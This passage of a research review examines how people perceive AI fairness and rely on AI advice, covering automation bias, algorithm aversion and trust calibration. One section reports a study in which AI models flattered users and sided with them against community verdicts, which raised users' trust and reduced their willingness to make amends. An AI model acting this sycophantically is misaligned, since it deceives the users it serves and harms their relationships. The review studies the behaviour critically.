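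Daish and colleagues conclude that charts showing an AI's bias made people's decisions fairer, but their experiment is poor evidence for this. The average gap between participants' accuracy for Black and White candidates was 26.6 points without AI, 16.7 with AI advice and 11.1 with advice and charts. However, participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in these conditions, respectively, and chance differences shrink as the number of decisions grows. Although Daish and colleagues judged from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, an unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance alone. The measured gaps are no larger than these.

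### When people accept unequal results

Applying the same standard to everyone can still produce unequal error rates. If a tool approves anyone with at least a 50 percent estimated chance of being entitled, it will usually refuse a larger share of the entitled people in the group with the lower base rate, because more of that group's estimates fall below 50 percent. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. A gap in a fairness measure may therefore come from real differences between groups rather than from discrimination.

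Tong and colleagues tested how people judge such gaps with a survey about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" was 88 percent accurate, and a model trained only on "Race B" was 78 percent accurate. The hospital had three times as much training data for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

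- 88 percent accuracy for both races
- 83 percent for both
- 88 percent for Race A and 78 percent for Race B

The survey's 28 questions combined seven versions of the accuracy information with four versions of the data information. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated systems that were equally accurate for both races as fairer than unequal ones. When the models' accuracy differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. It scored reliably higher than the system that averaged the two accuracies, but its lead over the system that gave both races the higher accuracy was less certain.

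This preference is surprising because 88 percent for both races would help Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that a hospital could achieve 88 percent for both, since most rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average.

Participants' preferences also depended on how much data there was for each race. They had no reliable preference among the three systems when accuracy was lower for the race with less data, but more clearly favoured keeping the accuracy gap when accuracy was lower for the race with more data. This is reasonable, because a hospital can fix a shortage of data, while a gap that exists despite plentiful data suggests that the cancer is harder to detect in that group.

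Participants in this study therefore took account of a likely cause of the inequality. But they never saw base rates, which Tong and colleagues thought would confuse them, so the study tests reactions to infra-marginality only indirectly. Overall accuracy also combines missed cancers with false alarms, and a patient may care much more about one than the other. The analysis includes 85 of the 380 people who began the survey, and most of the 85 had technical backgrounds. Patients from the group with less accurate diagnoses might be less willing to accept the gap.

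### Explanations that change the rating but not the AI

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) varied what people saw of an AI's reasoning while keeping its recommendations the same. The 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI was right about eight. Its six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, with three female professors classified as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

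One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third also saw highlights, but on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "she". The highlights came from two real models with different vocabularies, and the researchers chose biographies for which both models made the same prediction.

Participants who saw job-related words rated the AI's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, while those who saw gendered words rated it 2.54. Yet both models treated the men and women in these biographies identically. The lower rating may have been justified, because the questions were about the AI's procedures, and using the word "husband" to identify a professor is a bad procedure. But the rating was a poor guide to outcomes, since the model without gendered words made the same stereotyped errors.

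People who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52 percent of its recommendations, while those who gave it the highest overrode 31 percent. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the research, reports that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than people who saw job-related ones. They rejected more correct recommendations as well as more incorrect ones, so their accuracy was no better.

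The extra overrides did change who was misclassified. Without explanations, participants misclassified 41.3 percent of female professors as teachers but only 21.9 percent of male professors. This gap fell from about 19 points to 9.7 when the explanations highlighted gendered words, and grew when they highlighted job-related words. The job-related explanations therefore made the AI seem fairer but led people to make less equal decisions.

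The gap narrowed partly because people misclassified more male professors, not because they got better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The result also depended on the choice of biographies. All the AI's errors followed stereotypes, so doubting it tended to narrow the gap, which might not happen with a system that made other kinds of errors. Schoeffer and colleagues add that a company could design explanations to hide its use of sensitive information, which could make people rate the system as fairer and override it less.

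### Explanations and unfavourable court decisions

For people affected by a decision, the equivalent of overriding an AI is usually to appeal. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

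| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations moved people from clear distrust to roughly the middle of the scale, and people were still fairly inclined to appeal. The explanations increased trust largely by increasing perceived fairness. Feeling respected was the most important part of perceived fairness, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust.

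One interpretation is that people made a better-informed choice. Someone who understands why they lost may realise that an appeal would fail, and so avoid its cost and delay. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations help people understand how AI works and show that the court respects their need to understand. Respectful treatment is valuable even if it doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. Chen and colleagues found that making AI decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges.

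The other interpretation is that the explanations made people accept unjustified decisions. If feeling respected produces most of the trust, a polite explanation of a bad ruling could produce almost as much trust as a polite explanation of a good one. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no information about the AI produced about as much trust as real ones. In the Max Planck letters, even empty reasons made automated refusals seem somewhat fairer.

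A general description of how an AI works could also omit its most relevant weakness. Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports that researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found the quality of legal arguments could significantly influence every major AI model they tested. A litigant with a weak lawyer would want to know this before deciding whether to appeal.

The two interpretations predict different things about who stops appealing. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 20 of those rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 50 people appeal, including 10 of the 20 with wrong rulings. With explanations, only 35 appeal. If the 15 who drop out all had correct rulings, the explanations have spared them a pointless appeal. If people drop out at the same rate whether or not their ruling was correct, three people with wrong rulings will lose their chance of a remedy. An informative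 explanation might even increase appeals against wrong rulings by showing people where the mistake was.

The press release gives average intentions to appeal without comparing correct and incorrect rulings, so its results fit both interpretations. A court that counted a fall in appeals as a success could be discouraging appeals from people it had wronged.

### What calibrated fairness perception would require

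By analogy with calibrated trust, perceived fairness is calibrated if it rises and falls with a system's fairness on a stated measure, and stays about the same when only the presentation changes. The choice of measure matters because perceived fairness can't track both selection rates and error rates when base rates differ between groups.

To test whether perceived fairness tracks actual fairness, researchers would have to vary how fair the decisions are independently of how they are presented, and give participants enough information to tell fair decisions from unfair ones. A claimant with one refusal letter can't work out a system's error rates, so a high fairness rating from that claimant is weak evidence of how the system treats groups. The claimant can judge other aspects of fairness, such as whether the letter addresses the evidence. Researchers could test that kind of judgement by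 comparing ratings of accurate and inaccurate reasons.

Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people became more accepting of an AI's use of sensitive characteristics after learning that this would equalise error rates between groups. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose combining audits of a system with studies of how people judge it, so that the people affected can form "well-calibrated" judgements. Their project is still theoretical, and they say there is little research on how people understand the fairness of AI systems.

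Few studies seem to test calibration in this sense, though no review appears to have counted them. Mok and colleagues came close by varying both the bias and the supposed decision-maker. Schoeffer and colleagues varied only the explanation, and the court study reports no measure of whether the rulings were fair. Most of the vignette experiments on hiring and benefits can't test calibration between groups, because a single imaginary decision has no selection rate or error rate to compare with the ratings.

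## Why people follow wrong AI advice

Referees, unlike claimants, can check an AI tool's work before it takes effect, but users often let wrong advice through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later in medical decision support.

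Following wrong AI advice can have several causes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed this behaviour to how people divide their attention. Users may also find checking too much work, mistake a well-written answer for an accurate one, keep their own estimates too close to a figure they have seen, or lack the knowledge to spot an error.

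### Saving effort

Accepting advice takes almost no effort, while working out an answer can take a lot. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can lead even a rational, fully informed person to follow advice that is worse than their own judgement. In their model, the person accepts the AI's answer if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − (cost of effort ÷ difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer)

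Suppose a referee who works through the files decides 85 percent of appeals correctly, and an AI tool that drafts rulings is right 80 percent of the time. A correct ruling is worth $50 more to the referee than a wrong one, and the extra work on each file costs the referee the equivalent of $5. The referee will then accept drafts from any tool that is right at least 75 percent of the time. Over 100 appeals, signing every draft saves the referee $500 of effort and costs $250 in extra mistakes. The claimants get five more wrong rulings and none of the savings, so a policy that is rational for the user can still be bad for the people whose cases are being decided.

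Holstein and colleagues tested the effort explanation with 180 people who classified distorted images with AI advice. One group could earn a bonus for solving an image themselves, but only when the AI had low confidence. This group over-relied on the AI less often than people on the usual payment scheme, and performed better. When the bonus applied to every image, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. These results support this explanation, although the selective bonus may also have drawn attention to the images the AI was likely to get wrong.

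### Fluency, citations and anchoring

People who can't check an answer may judge it by how it is written. DHInsights, a health technology publication, describes a 2025 study in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab showed people answers to medical questions without saying who had written them. Participants found the AI's answers more thorough and easier to understand than doctors' answers, and preferred them even when the AI was wrong.

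Citations may have a similar effect on doctors, even though they know more. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an AI system that answers dermatology questions and shows its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

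In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not randomly vary the quality of the sources, so physicians who were already persuaded by CORA's answer may have been more likely to think the sources supported it.

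Anchoring is the tendency to start from a figure one has seen and adjust too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined it among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across an important threshold, 25 percent, to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a right answer in 38. The paper reports the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent of all 560 assessments. The rate among cases where the AI was wrong must be higher, because it was not wrong in all 560.

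These experts had made their own estimates first, but this evidently did not fully protect them from following wrong advice. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants even accepted more wrong advice when they answered before seeing it. Anchoring on the first information available can't explain that result.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice require an answer to every question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, so that the AI would usually give wrong answers.

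In Study 1a, 314 people either answered questions alone or could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, about each one. Those without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those with access. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 new people and wrong answers saved from the model. The share of "I don't know" answers was 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it.

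The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question. Study 4 kept the reminders but displayed the AI's answer automatically.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
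|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI somewhat more accurate, probably because they relied on it less. In Study 3, for example, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions with payment and 5.27 without. Even with payment, they declined far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no reliable evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

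At these rates, a paid participant in Study 3 would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. But the researchers acknowledge that larger stakes might have had more effect.

Study 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6 and people got 28 percent of the questions right, so confidence nearly matched accuracy. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10 percent.

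The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose Step 3.5 Flash for its errors. They also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions. All three failed on the hardest one, about a character's car, but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

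Whether it is sensible to delegate to an AI depends on what people know at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues instead argue that the collapse of "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. With equal gains and losses of 10 cents, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, so someone who expected an AI to know most film trivia had good reason to answer. The stronger models' results suggest that this expectation wasn't foolish. People were wrong about this AI's accuracy on these questions, and they had little way of finding out.

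### The same chatbot, right and wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the accuracy of the advice instead of making nearly all of it wrong. Participants solved seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

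The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without AI solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to a chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8 percent, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway.

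A user who feels surer after reading wrong advice has less reason to check it. In one study, average confidence was 77.0 percent with access to a chatbot and 65.3 percent without, and it was not reliably lower among people who had faced more wrong answers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who received AI advice gained more confidence in both themselves and the AI than people who did not.

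In two studies, time pressure had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate, but those who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3 versus 74.6 percent). In the tumour cell study, time pressure did not make experts abandon right answers more often, though it seemed to make their errors larger.

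In the third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for those without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. They still got only 45.5 percent of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent on a puzzle without AI.

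The improvement was larger than the one that payment produced in the film experiments. Feedback may be one reason, since it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. Trying harder could also help more with the puzzles than with the film questions, because people can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen.

### Doctors, experts and novices

Wrong advice also affects professionals, including those with training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About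 70 percent of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, physicians lost about 28 points on each of them. But every physician in the trial had access to AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the harm of wrong advice rather than the absence of right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline, and their accuracy fell significantly below it when the advice was wrong.

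Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. So many errors straight after a perfect run make an unusually severe test, so these figures probably exaggerate the harm from a well-tested system.

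Novices also have more to gain from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* concludes that inexperienced readers see the largest gains and face the largest risks. This fits the explanation that people follow wrong advice when they can't check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that users defer more as an AI's output gets harder to verify.

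Experts may resist wrong advice because they recognise errors, or because they give little weight to any advice, as the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study did. A study that gives experts only wrong advice can't distinguish the two explanations, because experts who ignored all advice would also resist every wrong recommendation.

### Trust in an AI that agrees

People may also trust an AI more because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the community had judged the poster to be at fault, the models disagreed with that judgment 51 percent of the time on average. The tests took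 place between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined being the poster in such a dispute and read an AI response that either sided with them or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

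| Difference when the AI took the user's side | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants called the agreeable AI objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. In the imagined disputes, participants placed more trust in the response that contradicted the community's verdict, which was arguably the worse advice. The real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody knew who was right. Neither experiment included a neutral AI, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of an AI that criticised people rather than attraction to one that flattered them.

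An AI can reinforce a mistake by confirming it, even without flattery. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help and generally used it well. Wrong advice misled them only 1.7 percent of the time when they had started out right, and they missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities for help. But when one AI had confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 percent of the time.

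### When following wrong advice is a good policy

Even a very accurate system is sometimes wrong, so a user who follows its wrong advice has not necessarily trusted it too much. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the philosophical case for deference, known as the track-record argument. According to this argument, if a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you will get the most answers right by adopting its view and setting your own reasons aside. Giving weight to your own less accurate judgement would lead to more errors.

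In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians started with 521 right answers out of 736. CORA was right in 171 of the cases they got wrong, and wrong in 48 of the cases they got right. We can use these counts to work out how other policies would have done.

| Policy | Mistakes corrected | Right answers given up | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore CORA | 0 | 0 | 521 (70.8%) |
| What the physicians did | 110 | 23 | 608 (82.6%) |
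| Always follow CORA | 171 | 48 | 644 (87.5%) |
| Follow CORA only when it is right | 171 | 0 | 692 (94.0%) |

If people had always followed CORA, they would have given up more than twice as many right answers, but still ended up with 36 more right answers overall. Other trials have had similar results. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

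The citations also look less harmful on this view. In some cases, either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. When physicians thought a source supported CORA, CORA was right in 121 of 144 such cases, so following it was usually the better choice. Physicians corrected 93 mistakes in these cases and lost 15 right answers. When they saw no support, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 such cases. Physicians who resisted it kept 23 right answers but left 33 mistakes uncorrected.

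Following the AI's advice is therefore a good policy, even though some of it will be wrong, if the AI is right more often than the user when they disagree and the user can't tell when the AI is wrong. The policy leads to fewer errors as systems improve. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting its errors harmed accuracy in only 12.

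Even a mediocre AI can be worth consulting if people would do badly without it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it averaged about 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for those without. By these figures, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36 percent of the time. In the third experiment, people who received payment and feedback did much better alone, so the chatbot would have had to be right more than about 53 percent of the time to help them.

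The argument doesn't justify all deference. Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad, and an AI's errors may be more dangerous than a doctor's. In the CORA study, always following the AI would no longer be better than what the physicians did if giving up a right answer were more than about 2.4 times as harmful as leaving a mistake uncorrected. The physicians also answered exam-style questions for which CORA had found enough relevant material, so its accuracy may not carry over to the clinic.

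A tool's average accuracy can also hide a type of case in which the user is more accurate than the tool. In the earlier example of 100 benefit appeals, a referee who always followed the tool would do better than one who ignored it, but would needlessly give up 8 right answers in cases with conflicting testimony where the referee and the tool disagreed.

Lange therefore rejects complete deference. He thinks users should normally defer to a system with an established advantage, but reconsider if the question lies outside the area where it has proved reliable, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence the system probably didn't consider. For example, a referee who noticed that a draft ignored a claimant's pay records, as Nevada's tool might have done during its tests, would have good reason to reject the draft, however well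 the tool did on average.

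## Why people reject good AI advice, and how errors reduce trust

Even when an AI system is more accurate than they are, many people stop relying on it after seeing it make mistakes, or give its advice too little weight from the start.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates. Depending on their group, participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, both or neither. They then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

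People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, but seeing their own results didn't make them less likely to choose their own predictions. Avoiding the model cost them money, because its predictions would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. The same thing happened in a task about airline passengers, where human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so confidence in one's own ability can't be the whole explanation.

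Most people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who hadn't seen its results.

At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often each set of predictions was within 5 percentiles of the truth. The last row of the table follows from the average bonuses.

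| Results participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 37% |
| Their own | 48% | 27% |
| The model's | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

People who saw only the model's results had a much lower and more accurate opinion of it than people who saw no results. But they still thought their own predictions were more than twice as good as they really were. Because they had stopped overestimating the model but still overestimated themselves, they made worse choices even though their trust in the model was better calibrated.

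That doesn't explain why the people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model, even though they still expected it to do slightly better than they would. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They had little evidence for this. In the second experiment, where everyone saw both sets of results, people's average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in the practice round to 28.6 in the paid round. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people might accept algorithms more readily if they believed models could learn. Their experiments couldn't test this because the model never changed.

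Errors also make people less willing to use generative AI, but the effect can be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then stated the most they would pay to use the tool on a task that earned 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents with one error, 24 cents with three and 21 cents with five.

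A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents on such a task, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25. Bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20, so people undervalued the good tool far more than the bad one. People had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so, but even if they expected their instructions to fail 40 percent of the time, their bids should have fallen by 12 cents.

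### Recovery after confident mistakes

These experiments measured trust once, after people had seen a set of results. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked trust over a game of 60 questions. For each question, a simulated AI gave an answer and a confidence score. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

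The AI was normally right 70 percent of the time. Its confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right, ranging from 45 to 85 percent for right answers and from 20 to 55 percent for wrong ones. One group saw this pattern throughout. Another saw it for ten questions, then saw five wrong answers given with 70 to 100 percent confidence, then saw the normal pattern again for 45 questions.

The group that saw the five confident mistakes bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the other group. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent. After the faulty stretch, they won 4.0 cents per question, while the other group won 5.2. When the AI instead gave five right answers with very low confidence, bets fell less, but later winnings fell almost as much, to 4.2 cents.

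Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the game with different numbers of confident mistakes. In the last 20 questions, people who had seen five of these mistakes judged the AI about as well as people who had seen none (90 versus 92 percent correct), so they had relearned how to read its confidence. But they still bet less, at 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

The damage persisted to the end of the game, but a game took only about seven minutes on average. The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because someone who was sure an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it.

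### What a Bayesian would infer

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a belief and updates it by the rules of probability. Suppose one plays this game and wants to know how often the AI is right when its confidence is at least 70 percent. If the reasoner initially considers every accuracy rate equally likely, the estimated chance that the next such answer is right is:

(right answers so far + 1) ÷ (all answers so far + 2)

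In normal play, about a quarter of the AI's answers have this much confidence, and all of those are right. Rounded to whole answers, the reasoner's estimates develop as follows:

| After question | With five confident mistakes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 3 right, estimate 80% | 3 of 3 right, estimate 80% |
| 15 | 3 of 8 right, estimate 40% | 4 of 4 right, estimate 83% |
| 60 | 15 of 20 right, estimate 73% | 16 of 16 right, estimate 94% |

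Trust doesn't fully recover even after 45 normal questions. This reasoner assumes that the AI's accuracy never changes, so an old mistake counts as much as a recent success.

Someone who thinks the AI may have had a temporary fault regains trust much faster. Suppose that after question 15 they think there is a 90 percent chance that the fault remains. They expect a faulty AI's confident answers to be right half the time and a repaired AI's to be right every time. The odds that the AI is working again start at 1 to 9, and each right answer doubles them. After seven right answers, the odds are 128 to 9, a probability of 93 percent.

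Participants didn't know whether the fault was temporary, so staying wary wasn't clearly irrational. Their small bets are harder to defend, because gains and losses were equal. Anyone who thought their judgement was more likely right than wrong would make the most money on average by betting all 10 cents. Both groups bet too little by this standard, and the confident mistakes led people to bet even less.

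### Failures on easy tasks

People also have to decide what a failure on one task implies about others. With humans, a task's difficulty is a good guide. A student who can't add fractions, for example, probably can't do calculus. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason about AI in the same way, which the paper calls human projection. This leads to mistakes when different tasks are hard for the AI than for people.

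In one study, ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023, solved 82 percent of 414 problems from international school maths tests. It did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy, but participants expected it to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest.

Another part of the experiment showed people one of ChatGPT's answers and asked how likely ChatGPT was to have solved a different, hard problem. Failures lowered people's estimates more when the problem they saw was easy, and successes raised them more when it was hard. By our calculation from Dreyfuss and Raux's statistical model, the difference was about 5 percentage points for failures and 13 for successes. In this experiment, people inferred more from a success on a hard problem than from a failure on an easy one.

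Projection can therefore lead to over-reliance as well as rejection. In another experiment, 117 people assigned 60 maths problems to either a human or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. The humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. For a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems, the best choice was to give the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would average 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

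When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34 percent of participants used it for everything, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people compare a human-like AI with a person, and a person who can solve hard problems would also solve easy ones.

They found the opposite error in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey gave useless answers. Some of these were misunderstandings a person might have made, while others were stranger. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is useless but understandable, whereas a recommendation for baby food is bizarre. Afterwards, 49 percent of the people who saw understandable mistakes chose to receive a link to Dewey instead of links to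 articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw strange ones. Few people in either group went on to use it (about 15 and 6).

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are useful. But participants saw only failures, so they couldn't know that most answers were useful. A strange mistake may also be a fair reason for caution, since it is harder to predict when the next one will happen.

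Research on other systems has produced similar findings. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites evidence that people underestimate the reliability of object detectors that fail on images humans find easy. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they are not. In the betting game, confident mistakes about maths or trivia also reduced bets on the other subject, but by less. All of those answers came from the same AI, so the game can't show whether distrust spreads to other systems.

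The diagram experiment is the main evidence against projection. Anthis and colleagues put the errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and predicted that errors on simple ones would reduce bids more. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more. The researchers suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors they can see clearly. People rely on calculators, for example, which are excellent at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

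### Good advice that goes unused

People can also underuse an adviser that hasn't made an obvious mistake. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people made perceptual judgements with help from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence reflected it. People relied more on some advisers than on others, and the advice improved their decisions, but they gained less than an ideal Bayesian would have.

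University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) attributes the shortfall to people giving too much weight to their own judgement and having trouble applying what they knew about an adviser to individual cases. They might accept that the adviser was usually better than they were, but think that this case was an exception. Both problems persisted when the researchers told people how good they and the adviser were. The shortfall was particularly large with the best advisers.

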